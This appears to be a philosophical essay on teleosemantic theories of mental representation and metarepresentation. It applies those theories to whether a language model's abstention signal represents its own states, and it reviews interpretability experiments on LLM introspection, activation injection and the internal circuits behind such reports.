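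Another difficulty is that a mechanism's effects form a chain. The frog catches a fly, swallows it, digests it and eventually reproduces, and each of these effects helped to preserve the prey-catching system. So the signal might represent a fly, something to fill the stomach or a source of nutrients. Papineau answers with Neander's notion of a specific function, which is the most immediate effect a component is supposed to produce when we treat it as a single unit. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, and the prey-catching system's is to catch flies. If the frog catches a fly but can't digest it, the fault lies outside the prey-catching system. Papineau had earlier argued that the frog's signal has no determinate content, and he credits Neander's notion with resolving the problem. Neander, however, used it to argue that the signal represents something small and dark.

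A simple application of Papineau's answer would undermine the proposal. The most immediate effect of the abstention mechanism is that the model writes "I don't know", which can happen whether or not the answer would have been false. No particular condition has to hold for the mechanism to succeed, so the direction would be only a command. Papineau also says that functions are always advantageous effects, which suggests how to avoid this result. Declining to answer isn't an advantage in itself, because it loses a point on each of the 510 questions that the model can answer. The first advantageous effect in the chain is preventing a wrong answer.

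This still doesn't separate a false answer from one that the program would mark as wrong. If the program made no mistakes during training, it marked answers as wrong exactly when they were false. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, argues that a teleosemantic theory can tolerate such cases. A signal may satisfy the theory's conditions for several contents, which together make up its "indeterminacy profile", and this may be a fact about the signal rather than a defect in the theory. It doesn't follow that a signal can mean anything, since Bergman expects a content to allow for error, make sense of the behaviour the signal produces, and correlate with the signal.

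*An answer would be false* and *an answer would be marked wrong* do about equally well on all three counts. Both are about the model's answer, so it may not matter much if the direction's content is indeterminate between them. It would matter if the profile also included *the subject is obscure*, because then there would be no fact about whether the direction represents the player or the model. A rarity detector correlates better with obscurity than with error. But obscurity explains abstaining only if we add that the model tends not to know about obscure players, whereas the prospect of a wrong answer explains it directly. Whether obscurity belongs in the profile therefore depends on how much weight we give to the producer.

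### Needing one thing and detecting another

The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined a case in which what triggers a signal is entirely different from what its consumer needs. Creatures called the kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives one of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. The kimu that inherit the mutation enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason.

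On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski finds this incredible. A kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. If someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. It seems much more natural to say that the state represents red.

Millikan accepts this consequence and argues that we must distinguish the properties a signal represents from the properties that cause it. A tortoise can represent food in a certain direction even though it can't see that something is nutritious. Neander and the philosopher Peter Schulte object that this view fits poorly with the science of perception. In standard theories of vision, the brain represents an object's visible features before any hidden ones, whereas a theory based on benefits can imply that the brain represents only the hidden property.

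Papineau's defence is more useful because it makes the answer depend on how the creature uses the state. We find it natural to say that the kimu see red because we imagine they have a general visual system, which could also help them find apples or avoid blood. The content of a state in such a system would have to suit all of those uses, and it might well be red. But if the state only keeps the kimu away from snorf, it is less strange to say that it represents the absence of snorf.

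The same consideration explains the case of the driver who slows down in fog. The driver's perception of fog has many uses besides preventing mistakes, such as deciding to turn on the lights or to stay at home. Its content has to suit all of these uses, and fog does. The athlete direction might have only one use. If the model also used it to decide whether to explain who the player was, obscurity would be a better candidate for its content, because an obscure player needs an introduction even if the model knows where the player was born.

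In the example, the direction is active for all 60 rare players whose birthplaces the model has learned. On Millikan's theory, each of these activations is a misrepresentation, but on a producer-based account like Neander's, each correctly represents a rare player. Measuring when the direction is active can't settle this disagreement, because both sides accept the measurements. Tracing everything the model does with the direction could at least show whether Papineau's defence is available.

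Millikan's view makes it easy for a signal to count as representing something about the model itself. A detector for unusual spelling could represent *an answer given now would be wrong* if its only consumer responded by abstaining and training had preserved that consumer because it prevented errors. The detector would have no access to what the model had retrieved, so a theory based only on the consumer's need sets too low a standard for self-monitoring.

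### A consumer that reads minds

In the cases so far, the consumer benefits when a signal corresponds to some condition. A more sophisticated consumer might apply concepts of mental states to the signals it receives. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *Dispositionalist higher-order thought theory (2)* that such a consumer can turn an ordinary perception into a representation of that same perception.

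Carruthers supposes that perceptions enter a short-term memory store, where various mechanisms can use them to form beliefs and plan actions. One is a mind-reading faculty, which lets a person think about experiences and distinguish how things are from how they seem. According to Carruthers, the presence of this faculty gives each perception in the store a second content, so a perception of red represents both red and an experience of red. No inner scanner has to create a separate representation of the perception. Carruthers uses this dual content to explain consciousness. On his account, there is something it is like to see red because the perception also represents how things seem.

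The theory is dispositionalist because a perception gets its second content by being available to the mind-reading faculty, whether or not the faculty thinks about it. One objection is that availability alone can't change what a state represents. Having a subjective feel is an actual property of an experience, and it is puzzling that a perception could acquire it from something that could happen to it but hasn't. The theory also seems to reverse the order of explanation, since people think "What a vivid experience!" because the experience is already vivid.

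Carruthers replies with an analogy. Someone who hears a weather forecast may believe that the afternoon will be cold and wet without yet inferring that it will be wet. The belief already has conjunctive content, but only because the person is disposed to draw such inferences. When the person does draw the inference, the belief explains it. So a disposition can help to determine a state's content, and that content can explain why someone exercises the disposition.

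Carruthers also gives examples in which a change in the consumer seems to change the content. A two-year-old and a four-year-old may both represent someone as seeing something. For the younger child, this means roughly that the person is in visual contact with it. The older child understands that people can see some aspects of a thing and miss others, and that appearances can mislead. The same situations produce the representation at both ages, but it supports richer inferences in the older child. One could say instead that its content stays the same while the child learns more about seeing. Carruthers answers that developmental psychologists classify children's concepts by the inferences they support, which is a reason for us to classify them that way too.

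In the other example, people wear lenses that turn the visual field upside down. At first everything looks inverted and they move clumsily. After a while things look the right way up again through the same lenses, even when the wearer is sitting still and thinking about something else. Carruthers concludes that the content of vision depends partly on how people are disposed to act on it.

These examples make it plausible that consumers affect content, but they support the claim about availability less. The wearers adapt only if they can move around and act with the lenses on, so their new dispositions come from using the visual signals in a new way. None of the examples shows a state coming to represent *itself* because a new mechanism has access to it. On the philosopher Michael Tye's rival theory, which *Why Should Our Mind-Reading Abilities Be Involved in the Explanation* (2008) discusses,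 an experience is conscious if its content is suitably poised for use in forming beliefs and making decisions, and mind-reading has no special role. In 2011 Carruthers too was inclined to think that consciousness consists in widely broadcast first-order content rather than in higher-order representation, according to Closer To Truth's *Carruthers First Order Representationalism*.

Carruthers prefers a version of consumer semantics in which content depends on the inferences a system is disposed to draw, whether or not selection favoured them. Millikan's theory requires more than a perception's availability to a mind-reading faculty, because it derives functions from what a mechanism's predecessors did. Such a faculty would affect a perception's content only if its predecessors had actually used perceptions in this way and had survived partly because they did.

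The difference matters for a transformer because almost every activation can affect the layers that produce "I think" or "I'm not sure". If such access were enough, almost every activation would be about the model, as the quick argument from inputs implied. Carruthers's theory avoids this result by requiring a consumer that has concepts of experience and can apply them to the states it receives. A mechanism that only turns a strong activation into "I don't know" needs no such concepts, so its access to the athlete direction would not give that direction a second content.

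## Shea's view: error signals can represent other representations

Carruthers's theory requires a consumer with concepts of experience. Shea thinks much simpler mechanisms can represent representations, even in animals that have no concept of a thought. His main example is a signal that helps animals learn from rewards by correcting what they expect.

### Learning from unexpected rewards

The algorithm behind this signal came from computer science. A system keeps an estimate *V* of how much reward an action brings on average. When it tries the action and receives a reward *r*, it calculates the reward prediction error

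δ = *r* − *V*

and revises the estimate by a fraction of that error:

new *V* = *V* + αδ,

where α is the learning rate. Suppose a monkey expects 0.4 units of juice from pressing a lever and gets 1.0. The error is 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expectation rises by 0.06, to 0.46. If the next press also brings 1.0, the error is 0.54 and the expectation rises to 0.514.

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain seem to signal this error. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded them in monkeys that had learned to expect juice about a second after a cue, such as a light or a sound. When juice arrived without the cue, the neurons fired in a burst. When the cue came first, they fired at the cue and did not respond to the juice. When the cue came but the juice didn't, their firing dropped at the time the juice was due. Their response to the same amount of juice depended on what the monkey expected,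 so they weren't simply registering reward or pleasure.

Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that the signal both describes and directs, like Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations. It describes the animal's expectation for an action as differing from the current feedback by a certain amount, and directs the learning mechanism to revise the expectation up or down in proportion. Either content can fail without the other. If noise pushed the signal in the example from 0.6 to 0.9, the description would be false, and the expectation would rise to 0.49 instead of 0.46. If the signal was 0.6 but the expectation stayed at 0.4, the description would be true but the learning mechanism would not have carried out the instruction.

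### A test for metarepresentation

Under Shea's test, a signal that concerns another representation is a metarepresentation only if a "representational property" figures in the condition that makes the signal correct or, if it is an instruction, the condition that satisfies it. The test relies on the distinction between a representation as a physical object and what it represents. For example, saying that a price tag came out of a dot-matrix printer describes only the piece of paper, while saying that the price is higher than last week's concerns what the tag represents.

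The reward prediction error passes the test. An error signal of 0.6 is correct if the reward differs by 0.6 from what the expectation represents, and what a state represents is a representational property. The animal doesn't need the concept of an expectation for its error signal to have this correctness condition, just as a bee doesn't need the concept of an angle to dance.

The signal is useful for learning because it corresponds to the gap between the reward and what the monkey *expects*. Suppose the lever delivers 1.0 on 70% of presses and nothing on the others, so the true average is 0.7, and the monkey expects 0.4. The prediction error is 0.6 on 70% of presses and −0.4 on the rest. It averages 0.3, which pushes the expectation towards 0.7. A simpler description is that the signal represents how much better or worse the reward was than what the lever usually brings. That would be a fact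 about the lever, so the signal would be a first-order representation. But a signal that tracked this gap would be 0.3 on 70% of presses and −0.7 on the rest. It would average zero, so the expectation would have no tendency to improve.

The error signal represents an expectation only as differing from the latest feedback, which doesn't imply that the expectation is false. A monkey that expects exactly 0.7 is right about the average, but every press produces an error because no single press brings 0.7. If a monkey that expects 0.4 gets nothing, the error lowers its expectation to 0.36, which is further from the true average. *The answer being formed is probably false* would be a more ambitious content, though both contents pass the test.

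A neuroscientist might also describe the signal as tracking the gap between two firing rates. Under that description, the signal would be about other brain states only as physical objects, like the remark about the printer. We need a general theory of what determines content to explain why this description is wrong.

### Task functions and exploitable relations

Shea proposes such a theory in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). It starts from what a whole system achieves. An outcome is a *robust outcome function* of a system if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. A ball that shakes itself would reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but reaching the bottom isn't a robust outcome function of the ball because the ball doesn't respond to inputs.

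An outcome is a *stabilised function* if its past effects help to explain why the system still produces it. Shea recognises three ways for this to happen: natural selection, learning from feedback, and the survival of an individual organism. People learn from feedback in an experiment where they gain 100 points for touching one circle on a screen, lose 100 for touching a circle that overlaps it, and learn where to aim. Survival plays this role in *E. coli* bacteria, which tumble in a new direction when they detect a rising concentration of a harmful chemical. A bacterium that does so is more likely to survive and tumble again. A *task function* is a robust outcome that is either stabilised or one that someone deliberately designed the system to produce.

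Systems often perform their task functions by using states that stand in *exploitable relations* to the world, such as correlation and structural correspondence. The rat hippocampus is an example of structural correspondence. Certain cells fire at particular places, and the rat can plan routes because cells that fire together correspond to places that are close together. For correlation, Shea holds that a state *R* represents a condition *C* if the correlation between them plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions through the algorithm it carries out. The role is mediated if the explanation also depends on *C* correlating with something else. The frog's visual signal correlates with small black things, but this explains the frog's survival only if we add that small black things tend to be nutritious. The signal represents nutritious flying objects because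 its correlation with them explains the frog's survival without such an addition.

Shea illustrates the theory with a robot that moves along a line to a power source and stops. One internal state correlates with the robot's position, and another correlates with the location of the power source. The robot subtracts the first state from the second, and the result is a third state that sets its speed. On Shea's theory, this third state represents the robot's distance from the power source.

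Like a reward prediction error, the distance signal is the difference between two other representations, but it isn't a metarepresentation. The robot gets to the power source because the signal corresponds to the distance. Suppose the power source is really at 6, so the robot has the source's location wrong. The distance signal is then wrong too, because it is 3 and the true distance is 1. By contrast, if a monkey expects 0.4 from a lever that brings 0.7 on average, and it gets 1.0, an error signal of 0.6 is still correct and helps the monkey revise its mistaken expectation. So whether a state that a system computes from other representations is about them depends on how the system uses it.

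The theory also gives us a reason to reject the description in terms of firing rates. The gap between the expected reward and the actual one directly explains why the monkey's expectations improve. A gap between two firing rates helps to explain this only if we add that those rates correspond to amounts of reward.

What the robot's location state represents remains partly indeterminate. The state correlates equally well with the power source and with *a place worth reaching*, and Shea accepts that nothing in such a simple system determines which one it represents.

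### How much information matters

Millikan and Shea agree that content depends on how a signal contributes to success, but they give different weight to information. In Millikan's theory, at least in its original form, the content is the condition that the consumer needs. For Shea, an exploitable relation is part of what determines content. A state that doesn't make a condition more probable can't represent that condition through correlation, even if the system would benefit from a signal that did.

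The psychologist Randy Gallistel objected that Shea's notion of correlation is too weak to fix content. In *Representation in Cognitive Science – Replies*, Shea answers that correlation doesn't have to fix content alone. A representation *R* only needs to raise the probability of the condition *C* that it represents, so that P(*C*|*R*) > P(*C*), and the task functions and the algorithm narrow down what *R* represents. An eagle call that is usually a false alarm can therefore still represent an eagle, as long as eagles are more likely to be present when monkeys give the call.

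In the example of 1,000 questions, the model would answer 49% of all questions wrongly, but 88% of those about rare players. It retrieves nothing for 44% of all questions and 86% of those about rare players. When a direction that detects rare names is active, obscurity, an empty retrieval and a wrong answer are therefore all more likely, so all three descriptive candidates meet Shea's requirement for correlation. Usher would compare the strengths of these correlations, whereas Shea would ask which one directly explains the model's success. If the direction leads straight to "I don't know", the correlation with wrong answers explains that success, and Shea's theory agrees with Millikan's.

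The two theories may diverge when a computation has several stages. Shea describes a system in which one state correlates with the colour of a surface and another with local motion. A third state combines them and correlates with the direction in which a whole object is moving. Although only the object's direction explains why reaching for it succeeds, the first two states represent colour and local motion, because these conditions together explain why the third state correlates with the object's direction. A transformer might similarly combine a signal that the name is rare with a signal that no birthplace has arrived, and use the result to decide whether to abstain. The rarity signal would then represent rarity, and only the combined signal would represent that an answer would be wrong.

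Shea adds that early signals like the one in the frog's retina usually have several uses, which favours a content like *little black thing* over *fly*. The athlete direction also arises early, at the player's name. So Shea's theory gives us a better reason than Millikan's to suspect that the direction represents something about the player, even if abstention as a whole exists to prevent errors.

Two other features of Shea's theory make it easier to apply to a neural network. First, it assigns functions to the outputs of a whole system, so we don't have to find a separate proper function for the later layers. Second, it allows the correlation and the system's use of it to develop together, as they do when people train an artificial neural network. In Dretske's account of learning, by contrast, an animal already has a state that correlates with food and learns to act on that state.

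But a task function doesn't guarantee representations. In *Representation in Cognitive Science: Author's Reply*, Shea discusses frogs that can still wipe irritants off various parts of their bodies after an experimenter has destroyed their brains. If they do this with a collection of separate reflexes, it may involve no representation. A language model could likewise abstain reliably because many unrelated triggers each make "I don't know" more likely.

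To find out which contents a system has, we therefore need to know what algorithm it uses. Shea points to a brain imaging method in which researchers first list algorithms that could produce a person's choices. Each algorithm requires certain quantities, such as an expected reward and a prediction error, and the researchers look for brain areas whose activity varies with those quantities from trial to trial. They then compare how well the algorithms fit the data. A correlation between brain activity and error would alone be much weaker evidence, because it wouldn't show what the rest of the system does with that activity.

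### Egan's objection

Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, accepts most of this framework but denies that it fixes content objectively. The frog's signal correlates with flies, with nutritious flying objects and with small dark moving things, and the frog exploits all of these correlations equally. An explanation that mentions nutrition is simpler and more transparent, because we have already described the task as getting nutrients. But in Egan's view, a preference for such explanations is a fact about theorists, so if it determines what the signal represents, content depends partly on what people find convenient.

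Shea replies that the difference lies in the causes of stabilisation. Suppose a rat in a maze sets off from a certain location and finds food, which reinforces its behaviour. One of its place cells was active at the time, and that cell's activity correlates both with the rat's being at the location and with there being a black dot on the floor. The rat reached the food because it started from that location, and the dot had nothing to do with it. Similarly, a fly's blackness doesn't nourish the frog. The right explanation may also be the more transparent one, but its transparency isn't what makes it right.

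This is a good reply when the candidate conditions contribute differently to success. Abstaining on the 60 rare players whose birthplaces the model knows lowers its score, even though they are obscure, and this doesn't depend on which description we find convenient. But in the frog and rat cases, something is present to cause the success, as when a fly nourishes the frog. A successful abstention leaves no wrong answer to cause anything. The causes would have to be the model's disposition to answer wrongly, or the wrong answers that it gave and lost points for on other occasions. Shea's reply therefore depends on a causal account of training, which the frog example doesn't supply.

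Egan also argues that content is dispensable. Once we have described the frog's internal states, their correlations and what they help the frog to achieve, we have explained its success. Calling one of those states a representation of food is a convenient gloss. Shea answers that correlations can explain how a system reliably produces an outcome, but not why that outcome counts as a success. We need the history of stabilisation to explain that, and content gets its explanatory value from the whole cluster of facts.

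Egan could reply that the history of stabilisation isn't a fact about content either. Even if Egan is right, we could still ask whether using the athlete direction helps because players are obscure, because nothing has arrived or because a state in the model is false. Egan would treat the answer as a description of the model's causal organisation, while Shea would treat it as part of what makes a content the right one.

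### Errors in perception and reasoning

Pain and Mann extend Shea's argument from rewards to predictive processing. Suppose someone wakes in the night, sees a sinister figure in the corner, and turns on the light to find only a pile of clothes on a chair. This doesn't match what the brain predicted, so error signals pass up through a hierarchy of models until one of them adopts a better hypothesis. Pain and Mann argue that the content of these signals, the size of the prediction's error, explains why revising a model in response to them improves its predictions.

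Pain and Mann acknowledge that their conclusion is conditional: *if* the brain contains a predictive hierarchy, its error signals are metarepresentations. They don't regard the existence of this hierarchy as settled, whereas there is strong evidence that dopamine neurons carry reward prediction errors. The error in the reward system also concerns a stored estimate for one action, whereas an error in the hierarchy concerns only the prediction that a model sent. Because that model represents many causes and their probabilities, the error doesn't show which part of it is wrong.

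Another worry is that the order of dependence seems backwards. Metarepresentations presuppose first-order representations, but here the first-order models depend on error signals for their accuracy. Pain and Mann answer that how a state gets its content is different from how it stays accurate. In their view, a model gets its content by resembling the structure of the world, perhaps roughly and innately at first, and error signals only improve the model's accuracy.

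Pain and Mann are less clear about what else the error signal represents. They say that when a trained rat is about to press a lever, the error signal also has a descriptive relation to the lever. But the signal is correct if the prediction and the sensory input differ by the amount it indicates, whatever the lever is like. If an illusion made both the prediction and the input wrong about the lever, the error signal could still be correct.

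Dopamine signals and the hypothetical perceptual errors compare a prediction with something that arrives later, but a model deciding whether to abstain has no such feedback. A closer comparison is people's sense that a piece of reasoning is sound. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea suggests that a feeling of reliability accompanies conscious inferences. For example, people may know that a card is yellow at the bottom if it is blue at the top. If they learn that the top is blue, most easily infer that the bottom is yellow. If they learn instead that the bottom isn't yellow, they can infer that the top isn't blue, but usually less fluently. Both inferences are valid, though the second probably feels less reliable.

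According to Shea, the feeling has roughly the content *this transition is reliable*, meaning that the conclusion is likely to be correct if the premises are. It affects how much people trust a conclusion and whether they reconsider it. Experience adjusts the feeling when an inference leads to contradictions or failed plans. These roles make sense if people rely on the feeling because it correlates with reliability. That correlation may be loose, and the feeling seems to come largely from fluency. Students can learn to distrust it in a multiple-choice test, where the most fluent answer may be a trap.

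A signal can therefore respond to a superficial cue and still represent reliability, which lends some support to the idea that a rarity detector can represent error. But Shea only hypothesizes that this particular feeling exists, based on studies of confidence in perception, memory and the conclusions of reasoning. Carruthers and the philosopher Joëlle Proust have both explained signals of this general kind without treating them as metarepresentations.

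With this example, Shea also widens the test to include cognitive processes. A signal of this kind now counts as a metarepresentation if its correctness condition concerns a contentful feature of a representation *or of a cognitive process*. Reliability is such a feature because it depends on whether the process leads to correct conclusions. A signal that a process was slow would not count as a metarepresentation, since a process can be slow whatever its states represent.

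### The test and the four candidates

*The subject is obscure* fails both versions of the test because its correctness condition concerns only the player and what people have written. The test also covers instructions, but *Withhold the answer* fails too, because a model satisfies it whenever it gives no answer, whatever the answer would have meant. An instruction to change a retrieved birthplace because it conflicts with other evidence would be more like the dopamine signal's instruction to revise an expectation. Whether any transformer components revise predictions in this way is an empirical question.

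*Nothing has been retrieved* is about the model, but it isn't about the content of anything in it. Rephrasing it as *no representation of a birthplace has arrived* would mention what the missing representation would be about, but there would still be no representation for the signal to represent as true, false, too high or too low.

The content *the answer being formed is probably false* passes the test if there is already an answer for it to be about. Suppose a player was born in Denver and the model has retrieved Chicago. A state in the model represents the player as born in Chicago, and the signal's correctness depends on whether that representation is false. In the example of 1,000 questions, this holds for the 50 false retrievals but not for the 440 empty ones, where the signal would be about a possible future answer rather than a present state.

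The wider test allows an intermediate case. People often have a feeling of knowing before they recall something, and Shea cites research showing that this feeling predicts whether they will recall it accurately. Similarly, a signal at the player's name could represent that the recall now under way is likely to produce a false answer. Its target would be a present process, even though the model had not yet answered. But the signal would have to track how that recall was going, not just whether the name was of a kind for which recall usually fails.

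Training involves something like a reward prediction error. An algorithm compares the model's output with a target or a score and adjusts the model's weights. But this comparison happens outside the network, and it doesn't happen when a user asks where an athlete was born. To work as a similar error signal, the athlete direction would have to depend on evidence already inside the model, such as a conflict between the retrieved city and other facts about the athlete.

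The monkey experiments suggest how to look for this, because the neurons responded differently to the same juice when the monkey's expectation changed. With a language model, researchers could keep the player's name, replace a correctly retrieved city with a false one, and measure whether the direction becomes more active. A rarity detector would respond equally in both cases. A difference in activity wouldn't be conclusive, because the robot's distance signal also changes when its location state does. Researchers would also need to show that later layers use the signal to stop or correct the answer, and that this succeeds because the retrieved city is false.

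## The first-order reading: controlling behaviour without representing oneself

Animals can decline to answer too. Psychologists have trained dolphins and monkeys to classify stimuli, for example by judging whether a tone is high or low. A right answer brings food, a wrong one brings a delay, and a third response skips the trial. The animals mostly skip when the tone is close to the boundary between high and low. People do the same and say they were unsure. The psychologist David Smith and colleagues took the results as evidence that the animals monitor their own uncertainty. Their critics explained the same behaviour without self-monitoring, and similar explanations are available for language models.

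### Animals that skip the hard trials

In 2008 Carruthers argued that strengths of belief and desire can explain these results. Suppose food is worth 1 to a monkey, the delay −1 and skipping 0.2. If the monkey's perception supports "high" with strength 0.55 and "low" with 0.45, answering "high" is worth 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 on average, so the monkey skips. If the strength of "high" is 0.9, answering is worth 0.8, so the monkey answers. These strengths measure how firmly the monkey believes something about the tone, and the monkey doesn't have to represent itself as believing it or as unsure.

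Carruthers adds a mechanism for cases where two options are almost equally attractive. Because perception is noisy, the option that is ahead at one moment may be behind at the next, and an animal often does better to pause and look again. The mechanism could produce this pause whenever two urges are close in strength. It would take the urges as input, but that wouldn't make it represent them, just as a transformer layer doesn't represent earlier layers' states merely because it takes them as input.

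Memory tests seem harder to explain in this way. Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, usually let them choose between a memory test and a guaranteed food pellet. Passing the test earned a peanut, which they preferred to the pellet. They did better on tests they chose than on trials where they had to take the test, although they could no longer see the picture when they chose. A first-order explanation is still possible, because a faint memory of the picture is about the picture. It may give the monkey only a weak expectation of a peanut, so it takes the pellet.

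Proust gives a different account, in which animals evaluate their own cognitive activity through feelings, such as a sense that remembering is going smoothly. These feelings depend on how the processing goes, including how quickly it reaches an answer, and they influence whether the animal persists or gives up. Proust calls this metacognition because the animal controls its own thinking. But it isn't metarepresentation in Proust's sense, because the animal doesn't attribute a memory or a belief to itself. The feeling presents an opportunity as good or poor, much as a gap in a fence can look too narrow to squeeze through.

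For Carruthers, the signal that makes a monkey skip is about the tone or the picture, while for Proust it is about how well the monkey is likely to perceive or remember. The signal Proust describes could pass Shea's test, which doesn't require concepts of mental states, so Proust and Shea may disagree mostly about the word "metarepresentation". Carruthers's account is the more serious rival to the proposal about the athlete direction.

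Either account could apply to a language model. A model might write "I don't know" because no city has enough support to beat those words, as Carruthers's account would suggest, or because its later layers respond to how the retrieval is going. We can't tell which from a list of the questions the model declines. Singh and colleagues observe that researchers studying animals had the same difficulty, and eventually needed neural evidence as well as behaviour to make progress. They also cite the psychologist Asher Koriat, who found that people's predictions about their own memory can rest on shallow cues such as familiarity, so even human self-knowledge may sometimes work rather like a detector for rare names.

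### The job description challenge

Ramsey's comparison with the thermostat is part of a broader argument in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). Ramsey distinguishes the question of what a state represents from the question of how it functions as a representation at all. Theories like Dretske's and Millikan's mainly address the first. Ramsey thinks that anyone who calls a state a representation must also answer the second and describe a job that the state does *by* standing for something, a requirement known as the job description challenge.

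Ramsey's example of a part with no such job is the firing pin of a gun. The pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement sets off the cartridge. As with the thermostat, calling it a representation adds little to the explanation. By contrast, someone can use a map to work out a route through a town before going there, and we can't explain how that succeeds without mentioning that the map stands for the town. Ramsey accepts that brains may contain maps and models of this kind, but doubts that mere relays are representations.

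A direction that only makes "I don't know" more likely looks much like Ramsey's firing pin. This is awkward for Millikan, whose simplest signals describe a situation and trigger a response in one step. Shea could reply, as to Egan, that content helps explain why some outcomes count as successes. Ramsey could answer that a firing pin can also succeed or fail at its function. Ramsey's challenge would be weaker if the model could hold the signal back, combine it with other evidence and use it for several purposes.

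### Labels that can be read off the input

Singh and colleagues apply these doubts to experiments in which language models seem to report their own states. They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on internal states in a way the input alone couldn't reproduce. The second is second-order computation, by which they mean a computation whose content concerns another state. They compare this to reflection in programming languages. Any program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

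Some well-known results fail the first condition. Ji-An and colleagues recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations on short descriptions of everyday actions, some of them unethical. They sorted the descriptions into two groups by how far the activations extended along a chosen direction, then showed the model examples labelled by group and asked it to label new ones. It did much better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

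But the groups might also reflect something in the text. Singh and colleagues trained probes on the model's input embeddings, which represent the words before any layer has processed them. For directions that captured the most variation in the activations, the probes predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. Other directions came from a probe trained to recognise unethical actions. When Singh and colleagues shuffled that probe's training labels, the resulting direction was still real in the model's activations but no longer had an obvious meaning. The model's accuracy fell to about what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

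A second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, is closer to the athlete case. They contradicted facts that a model had learned, for instance by telling it that an artist who worked in Paris had worked in London. From the model's activations, they measured how strongly it held its original answer and the contradicting one, and sorted each measurement into one of three levels. When they asked Gemma 3 27B to predict these levels from labelled examples, it was right 48% of the time for its original answer and 42% for the contradicting one. A probe given only the embeddings of the subject and the contradicting answer was right 57% and 50% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probe relies on properties such as how common the names are, in which case a measure meant to reveal a model's beliefs can be predicted from such properties.

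### Injected thoughts and planted ones

Privileged access is easier to ensure if researchers change the activations but not the text. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them, and asked whether they detected one. To make a vector for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Adding this vector to the residual stream is ordinary steering. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

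Lindsey used only two kinds of trial, so *my activations were altered* and *something is unusual* were true on exactly the same occasions. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but included a passage in the prompt saying that the model was obsessed with some concept and had to mention it in every response. They used 32 concepts and five open models. In one version, the models could answer only that an injection had or had not occurred. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 11% of the trials that had one, and in 49% of those with a manipulated prompt.

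In the other version, the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. These are Llama 3.1 70B's answers with one of the two wordings that Singh and colleagues tried:

| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

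The model detected most of the injections, but its answers attributed them to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. With the other wording, it performed near chance. Qwen3 32B's usual answer was that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to irregularity.

Llama's answers still carried some information about the source. In the table, it answered "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after a manipulated prompt. The test might also be unusually hard. Singh and colleagues searched for the layer at which each model detected injections best, and in the main version of the test this was layer 2 of 80 for Llama 3.1 70B. Adding a concept so early may not differ much from adding words about it to the prompt.

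The test also can't settle whether a model monitors itself, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. A model that does might still fail, because it might represent what an internal state is about without registering where the state came from. A model could also tell injections from prompts by some superficial trace that injections leave, much as their imagined rule detects tampering by the length of an activation vector.

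### Circuits that produce the report

Under that rule, longer vectors should be easier to detect. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B and found a weak negative correlation (−0.15) between vector length and detection rate. The model detected injections 38% of the time on average, with no false alarms, but the rate ranged from 0% for "silk" to 100% for "garlic".

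Macar and colleagues then traced how an injection leads to a report. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that approximate a multi-layer perceptron's computation using separate features. In the later layers, they found about 200 "gate" features that are active without an injection and push the model towards answering "No". An injection activates a very large number of weaker features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates. Resetting the gates to their values without an injection cut detection from 40% to 10%. Copying the gates' suppressed values into a run without an injection made the model report one up to 25% of the time. Features that push towards "Yes" had no measurable effect, so the model seems to answer "Yes" mainly because something has suppressed its default "No".

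Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, made the question more specific. They listed ten words in a prompt, injected a concept at one of them or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the reply, so the model couldn't infer the injection from its own writing. Across six ways of labelling the positions, the three models they tested named the right one in 54%, 44% and 66% of the injected trials, where guessing among the positions would give 10%. These are the results when the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in order, along with two controls:

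| Model | Concept injected | Random direction of the same length injected | Concept's word put in the list, no injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 6.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Random directions didn't make the models more likely to name any position at all. This rules out a detector that responds only to the size of a change, and Zou and colleagues take it as evidence against a generic anomaly detector. However, they had screened thousands of words and kept the 300 whose vectors the models located best, and they didn't screen the random directions. They also chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts. The contrast would probably be smaller for a typical word.

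They found two groups of attention heads that affect the answers. In each model, a set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affects whether the model names a position at all. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, Gemma answered "none" on 81% of injected trials, up from 24%. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help to select the position. When the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, Gemma named the router heads' position 40% of the time and the gate heads' position 5%.

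Macar and colleagues had found no single attention head that mattered much. The two results are compatible, because a model that has to output the location of an injection must carry information from that position to the end of the prompt, and attention layers do this.

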